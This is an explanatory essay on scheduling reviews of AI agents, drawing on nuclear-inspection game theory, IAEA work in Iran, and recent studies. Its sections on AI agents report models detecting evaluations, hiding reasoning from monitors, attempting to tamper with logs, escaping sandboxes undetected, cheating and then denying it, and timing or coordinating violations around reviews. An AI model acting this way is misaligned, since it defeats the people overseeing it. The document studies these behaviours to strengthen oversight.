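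The case for random timing itself rests more on calculation. In *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time*, Lu expects savings that may be significant, because each visit takes travel and preparation as well as measurement. To have a 15% chance each quarter of finding one broken seal among 100, inspectors can check 15 seals every quarter, or toss a coin each quarter and check 30 seals if it lands heads. Either way, they check an average of 60 seals a year, but the coin toss halves the average number of journeys.

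### Planning for misuse

Misuse of a plant may leave traces for only a few weeks, whereas a broken seal is lasting evidence. *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021), which has three co-authors from the IAEA, compares schemes for scheduling random inspections when traces are short-lived. For each scheme, it derives the probability that a plant gets at least one random inspection in a year, and the probability that inspectors detect misuse within *T* days of its start, where *T* is how long the traces last. It recommends the scheme with the highest probability of detection if the inspectorate sets no other constraints. The team also built a prototype planning tool called TRIPS.

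The chance of an inspection in a given year can be much higher than the chance of one before traces of misuse disappear. If a plant averages one inspection a year, and is equally likely to be inspected on any day regardless of when the last inspection was, it has a 63% chance of at least one inspection in any year but only an 8% chance of one in the 30 days before a particular set of traces disappears. If the yearly chance is 20%, the 30-day chance is under 2%, so a rule like the one for fuel stores would do little against misuse of this kind. To raise the 30-day chance to 20%, the IAEA would need to make an average of 2.7 random inspections a year at each plant.

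The IAEA has little capacity for extra visits. In 2024, it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states. That is a little over two per location, although sensitive plants get far more. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, with no increase even for inflation, and this budget also covers work other than inspections.

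### Iran since 2025

All these schemes depend on the state letting inspectors in. Israel began attacking nuclear sites in Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, so Iran did not cause the first interruption. But on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and since then Iran has largely decided which sites inspectors see and when.

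The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the following months. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on new procedures. The IAEA gave notice of visits to a series of undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, and Iran at first admitted inspectors to only one of them, a research reactor. The IAEA protested that it had given 14 days' notice. Iran opened several more undamaged facilities that autumn but none of the damaged ones. In November Iran wrote that all cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council, and pointed out that the IAEA had made 11 inspections since August. Later that month, Iran ended the Cairo agreement.

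In February 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan. The tunnels had held highly enriched uranium before the war. The IAEA asked to inspect them as soon as possible, but Iran did not agree. Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel resumed their attacks on 28 February. They restarted in June at a single site, the Bushehr power plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In November, the IAEA's head told its board that Bushehr was still the only site inspected in the latest quarter, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

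Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which the head of the IAEA has said could be enough for ten bombs. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but by November 2026 its inspectors had been unable to verify the stockpile for 17 months.

Iran's choice of sites limits what the inspections can establish. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so a clean result there is no evidence about the material in the tunnels. The 11 inspections that Iran cited also provide no evidence about that material. An overseer who only counted visits would see some cooperation, even though Iran has offered almost none on inspecting the most dangerous material.

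The long gap has also made future inspections harder. Inspectors rely on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken series of seals, recordings and measurements that lets them trust an earlier count. The IAEA has lost this continuity for the damaged sites. When inspectors return, they will have to start from Iran's own report of what material it has and where, and verify it from scratch.

None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that Iran told the IAEA inspections could not resume under the threat of further attacks. The attacks of February 2026 had shown that the threat was real. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained and that inspectors had long been ready. Iran could have cited the threat of attack whether or not it had moved its uranium. The IAEA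 insists that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances, but the agency has no means of its own to make Iran comply.

### What carries over to AI agents

The IAEA sets inspection intervals by how soon each kind of violation becomes irreversible. An engineer could do the same for the billing agent, checking its payments more often than its invoices because payments become irreversible sooner. But a state needs at least a week to turn uranium or plutonium metal into weapon parts, while an agent can delete a ledger in a second, so no review interval would be short enough to catch some violations in time.

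She could also copy the inspectors' mailbox by having the agent write a summary of the day's refunds each evening to a record it cannot edit. A random draw would then decide whether she compares that summary with the bank statements. The agent would have to be accurate every day, because it would write each summary before learning whether she would check it. She can safely give notice of a longer review as long as a log outside the agent's control covers the time between the notice and the review. If two agents can move money between their accounts, she should review both at the same time so that neither can cover a shortfall by borrowing from the other.

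These methods work best when something can go missing. Inspectors at a fuel plant add up what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there. The engineer can do the same with money. But an agent that reads customer files without permission leaves every file in place, so this kind of accounting won't detect it, and the agent can leave the access out of its summary.

How the 20% rule applies to AI agents depends on what the agents have in common. A state needs to take material from only one store, and can choose which. A company that runs 100 copies of the same agent may instead face a flaw that all of them share. If each review has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, reviewing 20 copies gives the company an 88% chance of finding it. But if the copies can coordinate, they resemble a state with many stores, and can leave a violation to whichever copy seems least likely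 to be reviewed.

Unlike the IAEA, the engineer can also pause the agent, copy its records without asking, and set its access to expire if a review is late. Postponing a review would then stop the agent's work instead of extending the time it goes unobserved. Outside assessors of an AI company are closer to the IAEA's position. If the company delays their visit, they may only be able to report the delay, unless the law lets them halt the company's work.

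## Whether AI agents respond to review timing in the same way

Nuclear inspectors can assume that a state remembers their last visit, thinks about the next one and would rather they found nothing, but the engineer cannot assume any of this about the billing agent. Like most current agents, it runs on a language model, which developers train on large amounts of text and then on tasks that an automated process scores. Researchers have recently tested how such models behave when they believe that someone is testing, watching or grading them. None of the experiments described here changed the date of a review and measured the effect, so the evidence linking timing to an AI agent's conduct is indirect.

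### What the agent knows about past reviews

A nursing home manager knows when inspectors last came, but a language model retains information from one session to the next only if other software saves it and adds it to the model's input. The billing agent can therefore detect a review in week 4 only if the review leaves a trace it can find, such as an entry in its notes or a query in the database log.

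The engineer controls most of these traces, so she can arrange silent reviews more easily than a nuclear inspector can. But a review that finds a problem is of little use unless she corrects it, and the agent can infer from the correction that a review took place. This doesn't matter in the detection-delay models, because discovery ends the game. In a real deployment the agent keeps working, and it can use what it has learned to predict the next review unless reviews come at a constant hazard rate.

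*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes a framework for personal assistants that work for the same person for months. Before each task, the software gives the model a short record of how many review cycles it has completed, its budget and permissions, how it can earn a bonus, and when its next review is due. An agent cannot respond to a review schedule, either by working harder or by hiding things, unless it learns the schedule from such a record or from somewhere else.

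### Whether it can foresee the next review

Su's agent knows when its performance will be reviewed (after every 100 tasks in the simulations), but not which of its claims of success the overseer will check, because a scheduler picks those at random. Su argues that predictable checks are no better than none against an agent that exaggerates. That is nearly true of claims that the overseer checks immediately or not at all, but not of violations that leave lasting evidence, such as false invoices.

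An agent that isn't told about a review has to recognise one. Models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports AISI's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one of these tests.

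This does not mean that the model can tell a test from real work. To do that, it would have to wrongly suspect tests less often. Suppose one session in 50 contains a review, and the billing agent suspects a review in 96% of those sessions and 48% of the others. When it suspects a review, it is right only about 4% of the time. If it suspected a review in just 2% of the other sessions, it would be right about half the time.

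A test is also easier to recognise than a review of real work, because testers have to invent a situation and some details may look artificial. An engineer who reads last month's ledger is checking real work the agent has already done, so skill at spotting tests would help the agent mainly if she had planted something, such as a fake complaint, to see how it reacted.

It is unclear how much these suspicions change a model's behavior. Anthropic looked for them with tools that read a model's internal activity, which can reveal suspicions the model never wrote down. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of the effect's size or direction. OpenAI saw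 a more definite response in its own tests. 凤凰网 reports that agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them a monitor was watching, which left the monitor less to read.

Inspection models assume a party complies when it expects a check. An AI agent that believes it is in a test may instead behave worse, because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

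*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Engineers therefore have little to gain from making an agent constantly suspect a test. A billing agent that mistook real customers for test data, for example, might treat them carelessly. Engineers would do better to convince the agent that its work is real and that someone will check it.

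### Whether evidence lasts

AI agents ought to be well suited to announced reviews, because they work through software that can record every command they run and every file they open. If the log is complete and nobody can edit it, the engineer can examine week 3 as thoroughly at the end of week 8 as she could have at the time. The billing agent's access log covers only seven days, but that is a setting someone chose, not a limit of the software.

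A log that the agent can alter gives much less protection. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to change records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of its internal computing. The agents' written reasoning still revealed their actions, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in tampering with that reasoning. If such an attempt succeeded, evidence that would otherwise last would fade over time. An engineer who announces review dates because she trusts the log should therefore keep it on a system the agent cannot write to.

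Even a complete log of actions may not show why an agent acted. A false invoice could come from a misread contract or from deception, and overseers have relied on the agent's written reasoning to tell the difference. That reasoning may become less informative, and changing the review date cannot recover reasoning the agent never wrote down. In AISI's tests without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so it is not known how often models do it in ordinary use.

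A review can also miss evidence that is in the log. AISI asked models to try to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. A version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts in the least protected environment succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

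Suppose the engineer's reviews of the billing agent missed 45% of violations. With two announced interim reviews, the expected delay would be 5.7 weeks, which is too long to deter the agent. She would need a third review to reduce it to 4.5 weeks, and could not replace that review by questioning the agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models in another AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

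These miss rates will probably change from one model to the next. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how overseers' ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems was likely to change. UK AISI has since tracked the same abilities in its own testing and summarises the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind that summary, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. An engineer who replaces the model inside her billing agent should therefore estimate β again before keeping the old schedule.

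### Whether it plans across reviews

In most inspection models, the agent gives up a gain today because of a review that may be weeks away. Su calculates how much the agent must value the future for this to happen. Suppose careful work is worth 8 to the agent in each period and careless work is worth 10, but the overseer stops all future rewards once she catches any carelessness. If the agent gives each period γ times the weight of the one before, working carefully in every period is worth 8/(1 − γ) in total. If the overseer is certain to catch a careless period, as Su's formula assumes, carelessness is worth 10 once and nothing afterwards. Careful work is therefore better if γ is above 0.2.

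If the overseer catches only one careless period in four, the agent can expect several to go undetected, and γ has to be at least 0.5. If the company wipes an agent's memory after each task, γ may be effectively zero, in which case no promise about future periods can influence the agent. Su concludes that an overseer who cannot check much should build a long relationship with the same agent.

Su also simulated a long relationship over 3,000 tasks. The full framework reduced the share of false claims of success from 33% to 11.5%. Removing the long-term part of the relationship made almost no difference, because the immediate bonuses were already enough. Su wrote the agent's response to incentives into the simulation, so these results are not evidence that real models respond the same way.

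An agent that times a violation around reviews also has to remember its plan or work it out again in each session. If the billing agent decides in week 2 to wait until after the week 4 review, and its only memory is a notes file, it has to record the plan where the engineer can read it. But it needs no notes if every session would reach the same decision from the same facts. A session in week 5 that knows the review has just taken place, and that the next one is three weeks away, can work out for itself that this is a good time to start. An agent that knows the review schedule can therefore time a violation without remembering a plan, which gives the engineer some reason to hide the schedule from it.

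### What counts as a penalty

A deployed AI agent has no salary to lose, but training may have given it a tendency to seek approval from the grader, the automated process that scored its answers. A model can learn either to do what its developers intend or to do whatever the grader scores highly. Nobody can tell from its behaviour which it has learned as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

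To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at improving capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task in which they could either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

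| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding tests, the versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more as training went on. When no grader was involved, the influence of beliefs about what users or developers preferred stayed fairly steady.

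These results suggest that an AI agent can respond to what it thinks a reviewer wants, even if it has nothing else to lose. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor during deployment as a grader too. If the billing agent resembled the late version, it would take care over invoices it expected the engineer to grade, but would have no such reason to take care over work it expected nobody to grade. The engineer could then influence it through her review schedule, much as the inspection models suppose. But the experiment changed beliefs about what the grader wants, not about when the grader checks the work. It also used unfinished versions of o3 without the safety training that normally follows.

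After deployment, a bad review affects an agent's score only if the developers use the review in further training. But the engineer can withdraw the agent's permissions. Su describes five levels of permission, from reading files to spending money, with promotion after verified good work and automatic demotion after a verified incident. Demotion limits the harm an agent can do, even if the prospect of demotion doesn't influence its behavior. If it does, Su acknowledges a related risk, which is that an agent that values its continued operation has a reason to resist being shut down.

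### When the auditor is also an AI system

Companies also use AI systems to check other AI systems, and then training shapes the auditor's behaviour as well as the agent's. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this as a game between a solver that answers a question and an auditor that decides whether to audit the answer. The solver gains Ω from a persuasive wrong answer but loses *L* if an audit exposes it. The auditor gains *c* from catching a wrong answer, pays *a* for each audit and loses *f* for each false alarm. In equilibrium,

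probability of an audit = Ω/*L*

probability of a good answer = (*c* − *a*)/(*c* + *f*).

As in the basic inspection game, a heavier penalty for the solver reduces auditing but not violations, because *L* does not appear in the second formula.

This result comes from theory, and the experiments did not vary the size of the penalty. It also depends on the auditor being free to stop auditing. In a protocol that Agarwal and colleagues suggest, a separate judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The protocol selects that share after the solver has answered and shows the selection to neither AI system. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and reviews 10% of the unflagged answers. A solver that gains 2 from a wrong answer then does better by being honest if it would lose more than 20 when caught, even if the auditor flags nothing. Heavier penalties therefore do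 deter violations when the auditor cannot stop the reviews.

In the experiments, two copies of a language model with seven billion parameters learned together. One, the solver, wrote a program or declined to, and the other, the auditor, wrote a test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. When the researchers kept the default rewards throughout, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time by the middle of training. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common, so the auditor no longer gained by checking.

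That can only be part of the explanation, because about 60% of the solver's answers to new problems were still wrong programs at the end. The rewards also made silence the safer choice, because the auditor lost nothing by saying nothing about a faulty program but lost points if it wrote a test that was invalid, missed the bug or rejected correct code.

In another run, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards according to how well each had worked so far. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all answers, while they stayed near 60% under the fixed rewards. This was partly because the solver declined more often. It mostly declined problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it failed 86%, compared with 58% of all problems. On a separate set of 400 problems, it again gave fewer wrong answers than a solver trained with fixed rewards, but it solved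 fewer problems. The researchers ran each method only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

An engineer who lets an AI auditor decide when to review the billing agent could therefore end up with hardly any reviews, even if the agent has no influence over the timing. She can prevent this by setting a minimum rate of random reviews that the auditor cannot change.

### How much present agents plan around reviews

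These findings leave room to doubt that present agents plan around a review calendar, because noticing a test or favouring a grader takes much less foresight than waiting three weeks for a review to pass. Su's experiment with real models gives this doubt some support. It used two language models and 60 short tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, under four conditions, for 240 runs. In half the runs, the model was told in its instructions that its bonus and continued employment depended on success.

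That message had no detectable effect. The smaller model solved 54 of the 60 tasks with neutral instructions and 52 with the message, a difference well within chance. Only one of the 240 runs included a false claim of success. The models' capabilities mattered much more than the promises in their instructions. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing a second attempt after a failure raised the score to 60 out of 60.

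However, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Su reports that the models already solved three of the four types of task almost perfectly, so the message could affect the results of only about 15 tasks. The threat was also never carried out, and the models may not have believed it. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents instead of instructions partly for this reason. They also worried that a capable model would assume a stated preference was a test. Finally, Su's tasks were short and an outside program checked every answer, so there was no gap between reviews to exploit. Su expects exaggeration to matter more in long deployments where the agent controls its own reporting.

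Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could run many copies of an agent on the same long task, keep complete logs and tell each copy truthfully when its next review was due. They could then compare its conduct just after a review with its conduct just before one, as Gandhi and colleagues did for nursing homes. If conduct did not change over the cycle, the sceptic would be right about that model. The next model might respond differently, given how much o3's response to its grader grew within a single training run.

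Without such a test, the engineer can still work out how much it matters whether the sceptic is right. If the billing agent doesn't plan around reviews, its violations will start at random times, unrelated to her schedule. False invoices will then last two weeks on average if she reviews at the end of weeks 4, 8 and 12, and 3.4 weeks if she replaces the two interim reviews with random ones, averaging two, at a constant hazard rate. If the violation is a brief look at customer files, and the access log keeps records for seven days, the two fixed interim reviews have a 17% chance of finding the evidence and the random ones 15%. Fixed dates are therefore better in both cases, though only slightly for the access log.

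If the sceptic is wrong, announced reviews still work for the ledger but find nothing in the access log. The engineer gives up only two percentage points by checking the log at random, which protects her against an agent that plans.

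## What each timing rule costs the overseer

Random checks of the access log detect violations nearly as well as checks the engineer can plan, but they may take more of her time. To compare the timing rules, she needs to know how soon each would expose a violation with the same number of reviews, and how many reviews each would need to expose one equally soon.

### Delays and numbers of reviews

The table gives the expected delays for the twelve-week deployment, assuming that evidence lasts, reviews miss nothing and the agent starts its violation at the best moment for itself.

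| Timing rule | Delay with one interim review (weeks) | Delay with two interim reviews (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-chosen, with no cap below twelve weeks | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed and announced | 6 | 4 |
| Random, with reviews the agent cannot see | 4.4 | 2.6 |

Under agent-chosen timing, no number of reviews shortens the delay, because the agent can hold them all on the first morning. Under fixed timing, the engineer can work out how many interim reviews she needs for a target delay *D*:

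*k* = *T*/*D* − 1.

The overseer needs four announced reviews to match the 2.6 weeks that two secret ones achieve, since the formula gives 3.7. Secrecy halves the number of reviews needed here, as it does for the billing agent's five-week limit, so it is worthwhile if a secret review takes less than twice the resources of an announced one.

Secrecy saves fewer reviews when reviews miss violations. If the engineer misses half of them, the formula in Avenhaus and Krieger's 2010 study gives a delay of 5.2 weeks for two secret reviews and 4.8 weeks for three announced ones. Secrecy then saves her one review at most. If she wants a delay below five weeks, she needs three reviews under either rule, so secrecy saves none. It also saves none if the agent notices every review as it happens, whatever the miss rate.

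### Many light reviews or a few thorough ones

An overseer can also shorten the delay by checking more at each review. In the 2010 study, inspectors visit a store with 100 sealed casks on secretly chosen dates. They can come only at the end of each of the first three quarters of the year, and they want an expected delay of two quarters. Avenhaus and Krieger found three ways to achieve this:

| Visits in the year | Seals checked per visit | Seals checked in total | Checking time at five minutes a seal |
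|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 11 hours 30 minutes |

(The study prints the last total as 108, which is an arithmetical slip.)

If each visit costs *a* in travel and accommodation and each seal costs *b* to check, the total is *a* + 84*b* for one visit, 2*a* + 100*b* for two and 3*a* + 138*b* for three. One visit is cheapest whatever the values of *a* and *b*. Avenhaus and Krieger add that this might not be true if inspectors could not check 84 seals in one day.

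Extra visits increase the checking here because they leave the inspectors less choice of dates. With three visits and three possible dates, the inspectors have no choice, so the operator knows when they will come. The inspectors also can't move the visits earlier in the year, even though earlier visits would suit such small samples better.

With announced reviews on freely chosen dates, splitting the checking across more reviews adds setup time but does not increase the number of items to check. Suppose one of every 100 invoices is false and the engineer wants to reduce the delay to five weeks. She has to check about 140 invoices in total, whether in two reviews of 70 or fourteen reviews of ten. If each review takes an hour to set up and each invoice takes three minutes to check, two reviews take nine hours and fourteen take 21. She should therefore do two, the fewest that can reduce the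 delay to five weeks.

Lighter reviews become attractive when there are several false items to find. In the monograph's example with three false items among 100, seven visits took 34 fewer checks in total than four visits. The three extra visits are worthwhile if the fixed overhead of each takes less time than about 11 checks, or roughly an hour at five minutes a check.

### What surprise costs

Someone has to be free to carry out a surprise review on whatever day is drawn. If the engineer keeps two hours open every working day, she reserves 120 hours over the twelve weeks, perhaps for only two reviews. She could save most of that time by limiting the draw to a few convenient dates, but the agent could plan around those dates more easily.

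Avenhaus and Krieger's results show how much she would lose. They compared secret visits at any time of the year with secret ones on the three dates when Euratom's inspectors would be at the store anyway. Limiting visits to those dates raised the expected delay from 1.47 to 1.83 quarters with one visit, and from 0.86 to 1.33 with two. They still did not use these figures to recommend visits at any time, because separate dates would put an extra burden on the operator.

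In the billing deployment, the corresponding dates are the ends of weeks 3, 6 and 9. If the engineer draws only from these dates, one secret review gives a delay of 5.5 weeks instead of 4.4 and no longer deters the agent. Two secret reviews give a delay of 4 weeks instead of 2.6, which is no better than announcing reviews for the ends of weeks 4 and 8. Limiting reviews to convenient dates can therefore remove all the benefit of keeping them secret.

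A surprise review also interrupts work, because the agent and its customers can't plan around it. Fewer reviews can make up for this. Lu and Teichmann's *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* describes a method for nuclear plants that uses unpredictable, more intensive inspections. Preliminary estimates suggest that it would disturb operations less and use inspectors' time more efficiently. For nursing homes, the simulated benefit of unpredictability equals that of about 10% more inspections, so a regulator should accept unpredictability only if it raises the cost of each visit by no more than about 10%.

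False alarms hardly affect the best review dates, but they take up staff time. If 5% of reviews raise a false alarm and each alarm takes a day to resolve, two reviews add an average of 0.1 days of work, and sixty daily reviews add three days. An overseer who automates her reviews to do many more of them should therefore expect false alarms to become one of the main uses of staff time.

### How far automation changes the sums

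An AI system can read an agent's log before a person does. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a way to make this cheaper. A filter, called a gate, checks each action in the log and passes only suspicious ones to a language model for a full audit. The test used 149 runs from OpenAgentSafety, a safety benchmark for AI agents. The last column counts tokens, the fragments of text that language model providers charge for.

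| Method | Unsafe runs caught (of 81) | Safe runs wrongly flagged (of 68) | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 66 | 8 | 47,800 |
| Audit of gated actions only, after tuning | 59 | 4 | 14,600 |

The gate raises the miss rate from about 19% to 27%, but one full audit uses enough tokens for more than three gated ones. If reviews of the billing agent had the same miss rates and token use, the engineer could do 32 gated audits with the tokens for ten full ones. If each audit also had an independent chance of finding the violation, the expected delay would be 1.3 weeks with the ten full audits and 0.5 weeks with the 32 gated ones.

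However, an automated reviewer may well miss the same thing every time. If it does, and if the audits are evenly spaced and the agent starts on the first day, a violation of a kind the reviewer overlooks will last until the closing review. Under these assumptions, the expected delay is 3.1 weeks with ten full audits and 3.5 weeks with 32 gated ones, so the thorough method is better. Before the engineer replaces thorough reviews with more frequent but less thorough ones, she should find out whether repeated reviews catch what earlier ones missed.

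Automated audits also raise alarms that people must investigate. More than half of the runs in the test were unsafe, which would be very unusual in actual use. If only one run in 1,000 were unsafe, the full audit would wrongly flag about 118 of the other 999, and the gated audit about 59. At ten minutes per false alarm, the engineer would spend about 20 hours on the full audit's or ten on the gated audit's, to find at most one unsafe run. At that rate, halving the false alarms may help her more than saving tokens.

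Checking every task can also be an inefficient use of resources. One contract in Su's simulation verified every task and paid the agent only for verified success. Compared with an agent on fixed instructions, this raised the success rate from 54.4% to 63.2% but increased the average resources used per task by 63%, so the value produced per unit of resources fell from 7.09 to 5.06. Su's full framework chose how much to verify for each task and produced 16.67 per unit, but it also gave valuable tasks to stronger models, so the gain did not come from selective checking alone.

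### Where to spend a small audit budget

An overseer with many agents also has to decide which of their claims to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an overseer who pays agents according to what they report, audits some of the reports and penalises the false ones. One example is an American welfare programme that is limited to people with less than $2,000 in assets and can't verify every applicant's claim. In the model, the overseer announces her audit policy first, and if several equilibria are then possible, the agents settle on the one that is worst for her.

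Suppose a company runs 100 billing agents, and each reports whether it has cleared little, half or all of its backlog. An agent gets 1 extra unit of computing budget for reporting little, 2 for half and 3 for all. An agent caught falsely claiming half loses 4 units, and one caught falsely claiming all loses 5. Of the 100 agents, 70 have actually cleared little, 20 have cleared half and 10 have cleared all.

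An agent that has cleared half gets 2 by saying so. If it claims to have cleared everything, its expected payoff is 3 − 5*p*, where *p* is the chance of an audit, so lying is at least as good as honesty whenever *p* is 20% or less. If all 100 agents claim to have cleared everything and the company can audit only 20 of them, *p* is exactly 20% and no agent gains by being honest. Das and colleagues prove that no audit policy can rule out this outcome when the budget is that small. The company's best policy is to spend all its audits on agents that make the highest claim.

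With a budget of more than 20 audits, the company can announce a policy that responds to the pattern of claims and makes honest reporting the only equilibrium. It then needs only nine audits to discourage false claims, covering a quarter of the 20 claims of half and 40% of the ten claims of all. But nine are enough only because the company could do more than 20. If a manager noticed that it never used more than nine and cut the budget to match, that would make it possible for every agent to lie.

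In general, the threshold equals the number of agents times the difference between the two highest payments, divided by the penalty for falsely making the highest claim. Das and colleagues also show that an overseer who doubles every penalty can halve her audit rates without changing the agents' behaviour. She can also use a larger penalty to prevent violations, unlike the auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' game, who cannot commit.

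The simulations with three types of agent leave the lowest claim unaudited, because nobody gains by making it falsely. The billing engineer could spend more time on claims that would benefit the agent if they were false, such as a report that every refund was correct, and less on its admissions of trouble. If she pays for each audit instead of having a fixed budget, she can set a constant audit rate for each kind of claim. Das and colleagues found that adjusting the rates to the claims received does no better, as long as penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments.

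The model assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim, and that there are so many agents that no single one affects the totals. It also doesn't represent time, so the engineer can use it to choose what to review but not when.

### Why a cap can beat a fixed interval

An overseer who sets a cap gives the agent a limited choice. Economists call this delegation, where a principal lets a better-informed agent choose from a set of permitted options. According to *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), Holmström worked out in 1980 which ranges of options are best in various settings. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that economists have used the theory to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings and maximum tariffs. Without such a limit, the agent would choose high values too often.

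A small example shows what the engineer can gain. Suppose the right interval before the next review is equally likely to be any length from one to five weeks, and only the agent knows it. The agent always prefers an interval one week longer than the right one. The engineer's loss is the square of the difference, in weeks, between the chosen interval and the right one.

| Rule | What the agent does | Average loss |
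|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval of three weeks | has no choice | 1.33 |
| Free choice | always waits one week too long | 1.00 |
| Cap of four weeks | waits one week too long if the right interval is under three weeks, and otherwise waits four | 0.67 |

Four weeks is the best cap because the agent reaches the cap whenever the right interval is between three and five weeks, and those intervals average four weeks.

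The benefit of a cap depends on how far the agent and the overseer disagree. If the agent preferred an interval two weeks longer than the right one, the best cap would be three weeks. The agent would then always choose three weeks, so the cap would work exactly like the fixed interval. The general result for such problems with a single choice is that the permitted set shrinks to one option once the bias reaches half the range.

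An agent that is hiding a violation wants the longest interval whatever the situation, so it will always choose the cap. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* points out that an agent's choice from a permitted range reveals nothing about the situation if its preferences do not depend on the situation. When evidence lasts, a four-week cap therefore gives the engineer the same protection as reviews every four weeks, and she also benefits from the agent's knowledge if it turns out to be well-meaning.

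A continuous range up to a cap isn't always the best set of options. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) sets out a test by Alonso and Matouschek (2008). The test considers each possible situation θ, which here is the right interval in weeks. It multiplies the probability that the right interval is shorter than θ by the agent's preferred choice at θ minus the overseer's average preferred choice over those shorter cases. If the product curves upwards throughout, the best set contains a continuous range of options, a single option or none. In the example, the product is (θ² − 1)/8, which curves upwards.

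The test requires the engineer to know how often each situation arises, which is hard with a new agent. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) looks for the rule with the best guarantee in the worst situation. That rule gives the agent its preferred choice only where the two sides disagree so little that the overseer still does better than her guarantee. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) allows the overseer to draw the permitted set at random. Depending on the agent's bias, the best rule either allows some free choice near the bottom of the range or offers a default option with a gap above it. For review intervals, a default with a gap could mean that the agent may choose one week or at least three, but nothing in between. When one week is right, the agent might choose two weeks if it could, but not three, so the gap keeps it at the default.

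### A mixed rule

The engineer can combine the timing rules, since they protect against different things. For the billing agent, a mixed rule could have three parts:

- She reviews the ledger at the ends of weeks 4 and 8, so that no interval between reviews exceeds a cap of four weeks.
- The agent can ask for an extra review at any time, but its requests never postpone or replace a scheduled one.
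- A program outside the agent's control checks the access log at random times, at a constant hazard rate.

The cap limits how long lasting evidence can go undiscovered. If the reviews miss nothing, false invoices will be discovered within four weeks, whatever the agent requests. But if a requested review could replace a scheduled one, the agent could request a review on the first morning, skip the one in week 4, and send false invoices until the end of week 8.

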